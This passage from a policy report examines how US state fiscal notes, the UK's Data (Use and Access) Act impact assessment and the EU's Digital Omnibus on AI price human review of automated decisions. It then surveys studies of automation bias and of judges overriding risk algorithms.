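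Connecticut would need three people for its part of the work on employers' systems, compared with 16 in Louisiana. The two bills differ in other ways, but some of the gap is probably due to who does the checking. A state can make a bill look cheaper by giving the work to auditors that employers pay for, even if the total cost to the economy is the same or higher.

Estimates of enforcement costs also vary because agencies make different assumptions about how many cases they will bring. In 2024, Washington State considered House Bill 1951, on discrimination by automated decision tools. Its attorney general's office expected to open at least one case a year and asked for $1,076,000 a year, according to the Washington Office of Financial Management's *Multiple Agency Fiscal Note Summary* (2024). The money would cover two lawyers, an investigator, a paralegal, some administrative support and $300,000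 in direct litigation costs. The attorney general's office said each case would be complex and need technical experts.

Colorado adopted a law on the same subject that year, SB 24-205. In their *Final Fiscal Note* (2024), Colorado Legislative Council Staff expected the Department of Law to enforce it with no new money, prioritising investigations within "available resources". They also expected the trial courts to handle any new cases "within existing resources".

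That phrase means that the legislature will provide no extra money, but there may still be extra work. If a department with a fixed budget receives 50 complaints about AI, it can investigate fewer complaints about something else or leave some of the 50 unread. Either way, its spending matches the estimate. Washington's figure may be too high for a single case a year, but it at least shows legislators what the office thinks a serious investigation would take.

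Colorado's analysts also assumed that developers and deployers would obey the law and that few cases would therefore reach the courts. Full compliance lowers the cost of enforcement but raises the cost of review, because deployers carry out every review the law requires. The analysts accounted for the effect on lawsuits but not the effect on reviews.

### Colorado's baseline

Between 2024 and 2026, Colorado's analysts estimated the cost of one AI law and several bills to amend or replace it. All of the bills affected the same state agencies, but the official figures range from a saving to a cost of $4.4 million:

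| Bill and date of estimate | Purpose | Official effect on state spending | Estimates the analysts set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 24-205, August 2024 | Create duties for AI systems, including appeals | No new money | Courts: $673,957 and 7.6 FTE in the first year |
| SB 25-318, May 2025 | Narrow and delay the law | Saves $71,834, then $65,164 a year | None |
| HB 25B-1008, August 2025 | Replace the law with disclosure duties | Saves $34,490, then $66,745 a year | None |
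| SB 25B-004 as introduced, August 2025 | Rewrite the law | Costs $4.4 million | – |
| HB 25B-1009, September 2025 | Narrow and delay the law | $0 | IT office: $5.4 million and 33 FTE; courts: $839,000 and 6.8 FTE; regulatory agencies: $141,000 and 1 FTE |
| SB 26-189, May 2026 | Replace the law with notices and human review | Costs $56,286, in one year only | None |

The 2024 law required deployers to manage risks, assess their systems and let people appeal important decisions. Analysts included no money for state agencies to comply because they believed the law didn't clearly apply to any existing state computer system. Most systems that decided who qualified for a programme, or how much they received, followed preprogrammed rules, and the analysts didn't count these systems as AI.

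Colorado's courts, which run the state's probation service, disagreed. They assumed that the law covered any work a computer completed without a person. The analysts had good grounds to doubt this very broad reading, but they also set aside the courts' point that appeals could create work for probation staff. They reasoned that the duties would not start until February 2026, so agencies had time to study their systems and ask for money in the annual budget.

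Colorado's courts requested 7.0 full-time-equivalent positions for the 2025–26 budget, and the legislature's Joint Budget Committee gave them 0.5, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1009 Fiscal Note* (2025). The funding was for the probation service's case management system, which gives each person on probation a risk score. Half a position is about 800 hours a year under the German definition of a working year. An employee who spent all those hours hearing appeals, at 45 minutes each, could hear about 1,070 a year, but the same person would also have to document and assess the system.

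No other agency had received dedicated money by September 2025. The law had come to cover more software without being amended, because companies had added generative AI to products that state agencies already used. The state's Office of Information Technology was listing these products and assessing their risks, and agencies disagreed about which ones the law covered.

When the legislature held a special session in August 2025, the analysts used the 2025–26 budget as the baseline for several new AI bills. They assumed that this budget "reflects the amount needed to begin implementation" of the 2024 law. An agency that needed more would have to request it through the budget process.

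HB 25B-1009, for example, would have limited the 2024 law to decisions about employment and public safety, exempted smaller firms and local governments, and postponed the duties to August 2027. Three agencies said that complying with the narrower law would still cost them a combined $6.4 million a year and require 40.8 full-time-equivalent staff. The analysts agreed that some agencies might have such costs but attributed them to the 2024 law, so they estimated the bill's cost at $0.

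They were right on the narrow question, because a bill that only removes duties doesn't create the ones that remain. The agencies' figures may also have been too high. The IT office based its $5.4 million estimate on a complete review of the state's computer systems, although it had already started cataloguing them.

The analysts' assumption that the budget reflected what agencies needed is weak. The committee had given the courts one-fourteenth of the staff they requested, which shows what legislators were willing to fund but is poor evidence of how much work the law required. The method was also circular. In 2024 the analysts left the costs to the budget process, the budget then paid for half a post, and in 2025 the analysts treated that budget as the full cost of starting to comply. No fiscal note included the cost of the reviews, assessments and appeals that agencies would have to carry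 out.

The same baseline made it look as if repealing the law would save very little. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008 Fiscal Note* (2025) estimated that replacing the whole law would save about $67,000 a year, the cost of the half post. A few months earlier, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318 Fiscal Note* (2025) had counted nearly the same saving for a bill that would have clarified that the probation service's systems were not "high-risk". These figures are correct as budget entries, because the state can't save money it never set aside. But if the agencies were even roughly right, a legislator who took the figures as the cost of the 2024 law would have been badly misled.

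Another bill in the same session, SB 25B-004, had a much higher estimate. It would have repealed and rewritten the standards for AI systems, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025). The introduced version was estimated to cost $4.4 million, mostly for the IT office and the courts, and the Senate Appropriations Committee spent much of its debate on the cost, according to Colorado Politics' *Senate committee gives green (well, maybe yellow) light to artificial intelligence bill* (2025). The committee passed the bill 4–3. Legislators later cut it down so that it only delayed the 2024 law until the end of June 2026, which needed no new money.

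Neither the $4.4 million nor the agencies' $6.4 million is an estimate of the cost of human review. Most of the $6.4 million was for finding out which systems the law covered. The courts included "appeals of decisions made by artificial intelligence" in their $839,000, but combined these with software changes, documentation and audits. Nobody published how many appeals they expected or how long each would take.

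### The 2026 act

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, ten days after the analysts published their first estimate. FastDemocracy (2026), a site that tracks legislation, lists only two fiscal notes for the bill, so the $56,286 in the note of 6 May appears to be the last official figure. The legislature appropriated $46,190 of that amount in the act, and the rest is for costs such as employee insurance that Colorado handles in its annual budget.

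*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the act replaced the 2024 law, which the state had never implemented. Analysts again treated the current budget, this time for 2026–27, as enough to begin complying. They wrote that the IT office might have more work ensuring that state agencies followed the new rules, and that it could ask for money later. They didn't mention the staff who would carry out the human reviews that the act lets people request.

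State agencies could have more reviews to do under the new act than analysts expected under the old one, for two reasons. The first is that the new definition of the technology doesn't depend on whether it uses AI. In 2024 the analysts excluded most state systems because they didn't use AI, but the new text from the Colorado General Assembly covers technology that "uses computation to generate output" for decisions about people. It exempts tools such as calculators, databases and some spreadsheets, but a program that works out whether a family qualifies for food assistance seems to fit the definition even if it contains no AI.

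The act also lists "eligibility and renewal determinations" for public benefits among the decisions it covers. In 2024, the analysts had described these decisions as the work of ordinary, rule-based software. Colorado Legislative Council Staff repeated that description as background in the 2026 note but didn't discuss whether the new definition changed the conclusion. They listed as contacts the agencies responsible for IT, the courts, law, personnel, public safety and professional regulation, but not the departments that run Colorado's Medicaid programme and its other public benefits. Those departments would be the obvious ones to ask how many people they refuse.

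The analysts' silence may be justified for several reasons. The act defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", and a court might decide that a benefits department isn't one, although the analysts assumed that state agencies would have to comply. Agencies may already hear appeals from people who lose a benefit, in which case the existing staff would be part of the baseline. The limit to what is "commercially reasonable" could also excuse some reviews, although it is unclear how that phrase applies to an agency that doesn't sell anything.

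Even a modest number of additional reviews would cost more than the official estimate. At $50 an hour and 45 minutes per review, $56,286 would pay for about 1,500 reviews. If 5% of refused claimants asked for a review, the imaginary benefits agency in the earlier example would receive about 3,000 requests every year, not just in the first.

The right to review is due to start on 1 January 2027, but its enforcement is uncertain. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court ordered the attorney general not to begin enforcing it or any act amending it. The order lasts until the attorney general has finished writing rules and the court has ruled in the case. Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the right to review, so if a deployer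 ignores a person's request while the order stands, that person can't rely on the state to act.

Deployers have no official estimate of their own costs either. The attorney general's department published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the department had not quantified what the rules would cost businesses. He asked the department to publish an estimate and to delay the duties until at least 12 months after the final rules.

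The Chamber wants more time and would probably use a high estimate to argue for weaker rules. But it has identified a real gap, which the department had still not filled two months before the law was due to take effect.

### When agencies review their own decisions

Rules such as Iowa's put the cost of review on private insurers. The reviewing doctors' time would appear in a fiscal note only if a public health plan employed them, or if analysts expected insurers to raise the premiums the state pays for its own workers.

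That explanation doesn't apply to bills that limit state agencies' own use of AI. Agencies would pay the human reviewers with public money, so a fiscal note should include that cost.

California's SB 1248 was a bill of this type. It covered professional licences as well as public benefits. If an automated system suggested that someone wasn't eligible, an employee would have to review the case before the agency refused it. The Senate appropriations committee's analysis, reproduced on the page for CalMatters' *SB 1248* (2026), includes these costs:

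| Who would pay | Purpose | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Technology | Guidance and technical help for agencies (2 posts) | $574,000 |
| Department of General Services | Certification and compliance units (31 posts) | $5.28 million |
| Agencies that use automated systems | Human review, transparency and IT changes | "Unknown, potentially significant" |

The analysis includes a cost estimate for the two people who would write guidance on human review, but not for most of the people who would carry out the reviews. The state's Civil Rights Department expected only minor costs. The analysis has no figures from the departments that run social services and unemployment benefits, which handle many of the decisions the bill addressed.

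The $5.28 million may include the cost of some reviewers. The 31 posts are for an office that certifies small businesses and businesses owned by disabled veterans, and 25 of them are for analysts. If these analysts spent all their time checking automated decisions, at 15 minutes each, they could check 160,000 a year. The department didn't say how many decisions it expected them to check or how much time they would spend on other compliance work.

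The wording of the bill would also have made an estimate difficult. One clause required a person to review outputs that suggested refusing someone. Another required an employee or other authorised person to verify any output that "may materially affect service levels" before the agency relied on it, which could include approvals. California's licensing boards handle hundreds of thousands of applications, renewals and verifications a year. If they used automated systems for 300,000 of these and the systems suggested refusing 10%, reviewing only the refusals for 15 minutes each would take 7,500 hours, or fewer than five posts. Reviewing all 300,000 at the same rate would take 47 posts. An analyst could have published both figures and asked the bill's author which reading was correct.

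It was also unclear how many existing systems the bill would cover. California's Department of Technology had asked more than 200 state agencies whether they used, or planned to use, high-risk automated decision systems, and reported that none did. If that were true, and if the bill covered only such systems, the human review duty would cost almost nothing until an agency bought one. But the bill defined automated decision systems more broadly, and the Department of General Services evidently expected substantial work. The empty inventory and the request for 31 posts can both be good guides to the cost of the duty only if most of the work concerns systems outside the inventory. The committee held the bill on 14 May 2026.

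Illinois legislators have considered a stricter rule without a published cost estimate. House Bill 3567 would require continuous human review when state agencies automate decisions. Illinois General Assembly's *AI-Meaningful Human Review* (2025) lists the bill's progress from February 2025 to March 2026 and includes no fiscal note. In both years, the bill went to a committee on cybersecurity and IT and then returned to the Rules Committee. If "continuous" means that a person must look at every decision, the bill would require the most expensive form of review.

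Analysts most often estimate the cost of enforcement staff, followed by staff who write rules, approve auditors or keep inventories. These jobs usually belong to one agency, which knows that the bill affects it and has a reason to ask for money. Fiscal notes usually leave out the cost of reviewers. In government, reviewers are spread across many agencies, and each agency would need its own figures for refusals, review requests and review times. An analyst with a few days to write a note is unlikely to collect all of this.

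Agencies can still estimate a cost when they lack data. Washington's House Bill 1951 would have required deployers to assess their automated tools every year. Court officials assumed that the courts counted as deployers, but they didn't know how many tools each court used or how long an assessment would take, so they calculated a range. They estimated that each court would need between 8% and 50% of the time of a skilled employee, who would cost $150,000 a year. For 39 superior courts and 140 district and municipal courts, the total was $2.1 million to $13.4 million a year. Central support from two researchers would add $407,600.

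The high figure may be too high, because courts that use the same tool could share some of the work. The range also covers assessing systems, not reviewing individual decisions. But a legislator can see which assumptions produced the range and ask whether half an employee per court is realistic. The summary page was less useful because it described the courts' costs as "indeterminate" and left them out of the total. The only amount in its bottom row was the attorney general's $1,076,000 a year for enforcement.

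## How governments price the removal of review duties

When a government loosens a review duty, officials estimate the saving by applying the earlier cost formula to the reviews that organisations would no longer have to do. At the imaginary benefits agency, reviewing all 60,000 refusals cost $750,000 a year, and reviewing only the 5% that claimants challenged cost $112,500. Changing from the first rule to the second would save $637,500 a year.

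Errors in the original estimate carry over into the estimated saving. If the agency's staff spent four minutes on each refusal instead of the estimated 15, the old duty cost only $200,000 and the change would save $87,500. If the original estimate left out a cost, officials will usually leave out the saving too, because they have no figure to reverse.

The saving also depends on whether organisations stop reviewing decisions once the duty is removed. An agency saves nothing if it keeps reviewing every refusal. If it stops, it saves the reviewers' wages, but some wrong refusals that they would have corrected will stand. A government can therefore promise both a saving and unchanged protection only if the work it removes was not protecting anyone.

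Officials usually describe lost protection in words, but they could estimate it roughly. Suppose 3,000 of the agency's refusals are wrong and its reviewers catch them all. If wrongly refused people ask for a review at the same rate as others, 150 of them would ask under the new rule and 2,850 would stay refused. The agency's savings come to about $224 for each of those 2,850 people, so the change does more harm than good if the average wrongful refusal costs the claimant more than that. The break-even figure would be higher if wrongly refused people asked more often, or if the old reviews missed some of the errors.

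### The UK's £7 million saving

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on solely automated decisions. Previously, an organisation could make a significant decision about someone this way only if the person explicitly consented, a contract required it or a law authorised it. The Act lifted that restriction for most personal data but kept some safeguards, including the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

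In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), an impact assessment, officials estimated that the reforms on AI and automated decisions would save businesses £7 million a year, with a range of £0.7 million to £19.4 million. Nearly all of this is money that firms would no longer spend on lawyers. The calculation has four steps:

- 834,722 businesses use AI with personal data.
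- 13% of them, or about 108,500, find the data protection regulator's guidance unclear, and each spends £1,278 a year on legal advice.
- 20% of that advice concerns the use of personal data in AI.
- The reforms make a quarter of that 20% unnecessary.

108,500 × £1,278 × 20% × 25% = £6.9 million

The £1,278 covers four hours of a lawyer's time and two hours of a clerk's. The average affected firm would therefore save 12 minutes of a lawyer's time and six minutes of a clerk's each year, worth £64. The department acknowledged that it had little evidence for the last two percentages and tested other values, which is why the range is wide. The rest of the saving, about £14,000 a year on the department's assumptions, comes from fewer customer complaints.

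The estimate leaves out time saved on human review, although dropping reviewers is the most obvious way for a firm to save money under looser rules. The omitted savings could easily be larger than the official estimate. Elsewhere in the document, officials valued a police reviewer's time at £20.66 an hour. At that wage, if each of the 834,722 businesses dropped two 15-minute reviews a year, they would save £8.6 million in total. The department expected later regulations on automated decisions to have their own assessments, which might cover some of these savings, but the Act itself grants the main freedom.

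Because the department left out the reviewers, it also did not have to estimate how many people would lose a review. It discussed the effects on trust and privacy without putting a value on them. The campaign group Open Rights Group asked in *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public* how much "privacy, security and dignity" would be lost in exchange for the promised billions. The industry group techUK supported the changes in its *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024), describing them as a risk-based approach.

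Open Rights Group says it would cost the UK £1 billion to £1.6 billion if the EU's top court struck down the decision that lets personal data flow freely from the EU to the UK. The AI saving is about £70 million over ten years, so a 7% chance of losing £1 billion would offset it. That comparison attributes too much of the risk to the automated-decision rules, because the court would be judging UK data protection as a whole. The department also estimated a range for this loss, but it left its trade results out of the total for the Act.

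The £6.9 million also depends on the new law being clearer than the old one. In May 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, was still drafting guidance on basic points, including what counts as a solely automated decision, according to its *ADM impact assessment* (2026). Until firms know what the new terms mean, they may need more legal advice than before.

The £7 million for automated decisions is about 2% of the £307 million in yearly benefits that the department expected the Act to bring to business. An earlier version of the reforms, the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, lapsed when the government changed in July 2024. The *DPDI 2 Bill Impact Assessment* (2023) put the bill's benefits at £5.9 billion over ten years. *Data Protection and Digital Information No 2 Bill*, an official review of that assessment, attributed the largest effects to digital identity services.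 The bill's revised net saving for business was £98.3 million a year, and nearly all the change from the previous figure came from lighter record-keeping.

### Police reviews after the decision

One part of the UK assessment does estimate the cost of human review, based on the number of cases and the minutes each takes. Under the old rules, police had to tell a person about a solely automated decision that harmed their legal position, so that the person could ask a human to reconsider it. The Home Office, which supplied this part of the analysis, gave the example of software that matches someone to a watchlist of suspects. Telling the person about the match would tip them off, but having an officer check it first might take too long.

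The Act lets police act on the match and have someone review it soon afterwards, without telling the person. They may do this only on certain grounds, such as protecting an investigation or national security. To estimate the cost, the Home Office took the Metropolitan Police's rough figure of 100 to 500 cases a year, scaled it up to the whole UK, and assumed that police would use the new option in 80% to 100% of cases.

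| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews a year | 160 | 810 | 2,000 |
| Minutes per review | 1 | 15 | 30 |
| Yearly cost at £20.66 an hour | £60 | £4,200 | £20,700 |

The high estimate is more than 300 times the low one, mostly because the time needed for each review varies. Comparing two records to see whether they describe the same person takes a minute at most, while reviewing a case with several pieces of intelligence takes 15 to 30 minutes. The central estimate covers a total of about 200 hours a year for all the country's police forces, roughly what Renda and colleagues allowed for overseeing a single AI system.

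The Home Office expected police to use automated decisions more once they no longer had to notify people, because that requirement had deterred some forces. But it based the number of reviews on the current caseload, so the estimate will be too low if use rises. It also argued that police would choose the new option only when the benefits at least matched the cost, and it left the £4,200 out of its overall calculations.

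The estimate includes no figure for what the suspect loses. A suspect who knows about a decision can point out that they were abroad on the day in question, which a reviewer with only the two records may never find out.

The Act also removed a duty on police to record a justification each time they consulted or disclosed personal data in an automated system. The Home Office expected this to save £42.8 million a year, about 10,000 times the central estimate of the cost of the reviews. It assumed 67 million such occasions a year, at 80 seconds each and £28.65 an hour. The number of occasions comes from one year's data on four of the Metropolitan Police's roughly 600 systems, multiplied by three to cover the other forces.

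The Home Office reasoned that the justifications had little value, since an officer misusing a database would lie. That may be true of the worst cases, but having to type a reason could still deter casual snooping, and the estimate doesn't include this benefit. The saving may also be overstated. Until May 2026, police didn't have to keep these logs for systems set up before May 2016 if doing so would take disproportionate effort, so removing the duty saves no time on any system that was exempt.

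### The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI

In the staff document for its November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, the European Commission acknowledged that there were "no reliable calculations" of what firms were spending to comply, since most of the rules did not yet apply. It therefore based several of the savings on its 2021 estimates:

| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
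| End firms' duty to ensure staff know enough about AI | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delay the rules for high-risk systems | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Centralise supervision of some AI systems | 62 fewer public posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Simplify documentation for small mid-caps | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| End registration of systems that providers consider exempt | 1,485 firms × €100 | €148,500 |
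| Total | | €297–433 million |

Small mid-caps are firms that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. News reports have put the saving from simpler documentation for smaller firms at €225 million a year, but the staff document puts it at only €2.5 million. The larger figure probably combines this saving with the €222.75 million for AI training.

Even the €2.5 million looks too high. The Commission started with 38,000 small mid-caps and assumed that 41% used AI, a third of those also developed it, and 10% of the developers had high-risk systems. Multiplying these gives about 520 firms and a saving of about €1 million. The Commission arrived at 1,250 firms, apparently because it left out the 41%.

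The Commission gave no euro figure for a much larger saving, which would come from its proposal to let all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system. Previously, only the very smallest firms could use one. The Commission estimated that 7,000 more firms would benefit, but it had left quality management out of its EU-wide totals in 2021, so it had no earlier cost figure from which to calculate a saving. Renda and colleagues had estimated that maintaining a quality management system costs a firm of 100 people €71,400 a year. If simplification cut that by a tenth, 7,000 firms of that size would save about €50 million a year, although many of the firms that would benefit are smaller and would save less.

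The AI changes were part of a wider package on data, cybersecurity and other digital rules. According to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), the measures could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Businesses' share of the AI Act savings is at most €429.5 million a year, or about €1.3 billion over three full years. A separate proposal covers the GDPR's rules on automated decisions about individuals, so the table above excludes any saving from loosening them.

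### The saving from delay

The saving from postponing the high-risk rules depends on harmonised standards, the agreed technical specifications that providers can follow to show they comply. The European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. Without standards, each provider would have to work out for itself what the law required, probably with more help from lawyers and outside assessors.

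To estimate the extra cost, the Commission surveyed firms that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. Without standards, 20% of those answering the question expected their costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The Commission reported an average of 34%, which is what results from using 80% for the top group, the midpoints for the next two, and zero for the firms that didn't answer:

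(20% × 80) + (13.3% × 65) + (26.7% × 35) + (40% × 0) = 34

Leaving out the firms that gave no figure would raise the average to 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. But the survey had only 44 responses in total, and firms facing a cost have a motive to exaggerate it.

The Commission applied the 34% to its 2021 estimates of €100 million to €500 million for providers and €100 million for outside assessments. The provider estimate left out human oversight, which the Commission had treated as a cost to deployers. The Commission therefore counted no savings from postponing oversight, even though deployers would have longer before they had to assign anyone to it.

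That saving could be larger than the one in the table. On the Commission's 2021 assumptions, with one deployer per system, each year of delay would save deployers €96 million to €459 million. Providers would also avoid their ordinary compliance costs until the new dates, but the Commission counted only the extra cost of working without standards. But it listed the saving as recurring every year, although a delay saves money only while it lasts.

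Firms that had already prepared for the original deadline can't recover what they spent. Some consumer groups and other NGOs warned the Commission that a delay would discourage firms from investing in compliance at all.

The Commission accepted that a delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights. It judged the delay proportionate because applying the rules without standards might be unworkable or extremely expensive. This is a serious argument, since a provider that doesn't know how to comply may build poor oversight tools or withdraw a useful product. But the Commission did not estimate how many people would face decisions by high-risk systems during the delay, or how many of those decisions human oversight might have corrected. It had given no figure for the Act's benefits in 2021, so it had no earlier estimate from which to calculate the loss.

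### The law as adopted

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* put the amendments into law in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education by 16 months, to December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) did not amend Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, and said that the changes would not affect the substantive requirements for AI systems. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, describes the adopted regulation as maintaining the Act's core requirements. Oversight duties could still become narrower for some products, because the regulation allows the Commission to limit specific requirements where other EU product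 law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must show that the level of protection does not fall.

The largest saving in the Commission's table, €222.75 million, is based on its proposal to end firms' general duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, and to leave governments to encourage training. The adopted text still requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, though they no longer have to guarantee a sufficient level. If firms keep spending half of the assumed €1,000, the saving falls to €111 million.

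The original €1,000 figure was doubtful because the Commission based it on its own judgement, after deciding that the much higher amounts in its survey came mainly from large firms. The Commission also expected firms to keep training staff voluntarily. Firms save nothing on training they continue, though they may save money they had been spending on lawyers and paperwork. There is some evidence of such spending, as 54% of the firms that answered said uncertainty about the duty had added to their costs even though they already trained their staff.

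The Commission calculated that the saving could reach €1.24 billion by 2030 if 75% of firms used AI. The saving grows with AI use because more firms would be free of the duty, but the Commission did not count the effect of more people using AI at work without any guarantee of training.

### The missing impact assessment

The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment for the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its reasons were that the amendments were technical changes to rules that legislators had already agreed, and that there were no policy options it could "meaningfully" test and compare. It offered the staff document as an analysis of the savings and other effects.

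*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, compares this with the Commission's own rules. These require an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or when the Commission has a choice between policy options. In September 2025 the Parliament had also asked for an assessment of every legislative proposal.

The claim that there were no real options is hard to defend. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start soon after standards became available, with a final deadline in case the standards were late. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, asked for fixed dates, while telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates. The Commission also proposed removing the duty on AI training, but legislators kept a weaker version. An impact assessment could have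 compared these choices, including how long each would leave people without the Act's protection.

The Commission had a better case on timing. The high-risk rules were due to apply less than nine months after it published the proposal, and a full assessment might have taken most of that time. A delay adopted after the deadline would have helped firms little. This urgency could justify a shorter analysis of the new dates, but it is a weaker reason for not analysing permanent changes, such as those to training and registration.

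Registration shows how one-sided the savings were. Some systems used in high-risk fields are exempt from the high-risk rules, including the Article 14 duty to design for human oversight, because they do only narrow or preparatory tasks. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. The original Act required providers to register these systems in a public EU database, and the Commission proposed dropping that requirement. It estimated that registration took two and a half hours, or €100 per firm.

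Without the entry, regulators and the public would find it harder to notice that a provider had wrongly exempted itself. According to Niestadt, the EU's data protection authorities, doctors' groups and consumer groups opposed the change. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that broadly supported the omnibus, also wanted providers to register these systems or notify national authorities where necessary. The Commission valued the change at €148,500 a year and did not estimate how many wrongly exempted systems the database would have helped to find.

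## Whether the budgeted time buys effective review

A formula based on hours and wages gives the same cost whether a reviewer corrects hundreds of wrong refusals or agrees with every refusal. Most of what makes a reviewer effective costs money. Reading a claimant's documents takes longer than reading the system's summary of them, and employees with the authority to overturn a decision usually earn more. The cheapest way to comply with a review duty is to give a junior employee a few seconds per case, no information except the system's output, and no real power to disagree. The EU's oversight budget allows 72 seconds per decision for a system that makes 10,000 a year, which pays for little more than this.

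The best-known example of very brief review comes from the US health insurer Cigna. The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of work, compared with 75,000 hours at 15 minutes each.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software only matched codes on common, low-cost procedures, did not use AI, and ran after patients had received treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care. But patients could still be left with the bill. A quick look may be enough to confirm that two codes don't match, but nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctor's approval can't have been an independent check of whether the patient needed the treatment.

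### Accepting wrong answers

Researchers usually measure automation bias by giving people advice that is deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

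Training and a reasonable amount of time don't guarantee effective review. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, or 12.5 minutes each, and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected scores only in the three flawed cases, the drop in those cases was about 28 points.

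Every group in the trial had both AI and training, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI, or whether the training helped a little.

Wrong advice can also do harm even when the AI is useful overall. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI made the experts more accurate on average, but they changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's wrong estimates at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

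Reviewers may find it even harder to correct a biased system than one that makes scattered mistakes. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of job or loan applicants. One group had no AI, a second got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from an AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as often as the second group followed theirs.

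Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, so they had a financial reason to care about performance but not fairness. Reviewers at a real bank may be in a similar position. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. Most of the researchers worked for the European Commission, whose EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

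Experiments may overstate how much automation bias affects ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing realistic tasks found weaker evidence or none. But the radiologists and doctors in the experiments above were experts doing familiar work, so expertise does not reliably protect against the bias.

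### Overruling right answers

Reviewers who distrust a system can do damage too, by reversing correct decisions. Much of the evidence comes from US bail hearings, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial and often see an algorithm's risk prediction. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

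*Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), says the study covered 62 judges, so only about six of them improved on the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of whether they would commit an offence or miss a court date. A budget based on hours and wages doesn't show which kind of judge is doing the review.

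Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too much on algorithms. The first randomised trial of a risk assessment tool in court had a sample of 1,891. Judges departed from the tool's recommendations 30% of the time, and their decisions were no more or less accurate than decisions made without it. However, Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that a 2023 analysis of the trial covered only one judge, which is weak evidence about courts in general.

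Albright found a stronger influence on close cases, where lenient bail decisions rose by 30% to 40% when the algorithm recommended leniency. One explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the defendant then commits a crime. By the same logic, a benefits officer who overrules a system takes a personal risk, even with full legal authority to overrule it.

People may also fail to step in where they could help most. Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on an algorithm's least accurate recommendations.

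### What time, training and workload change

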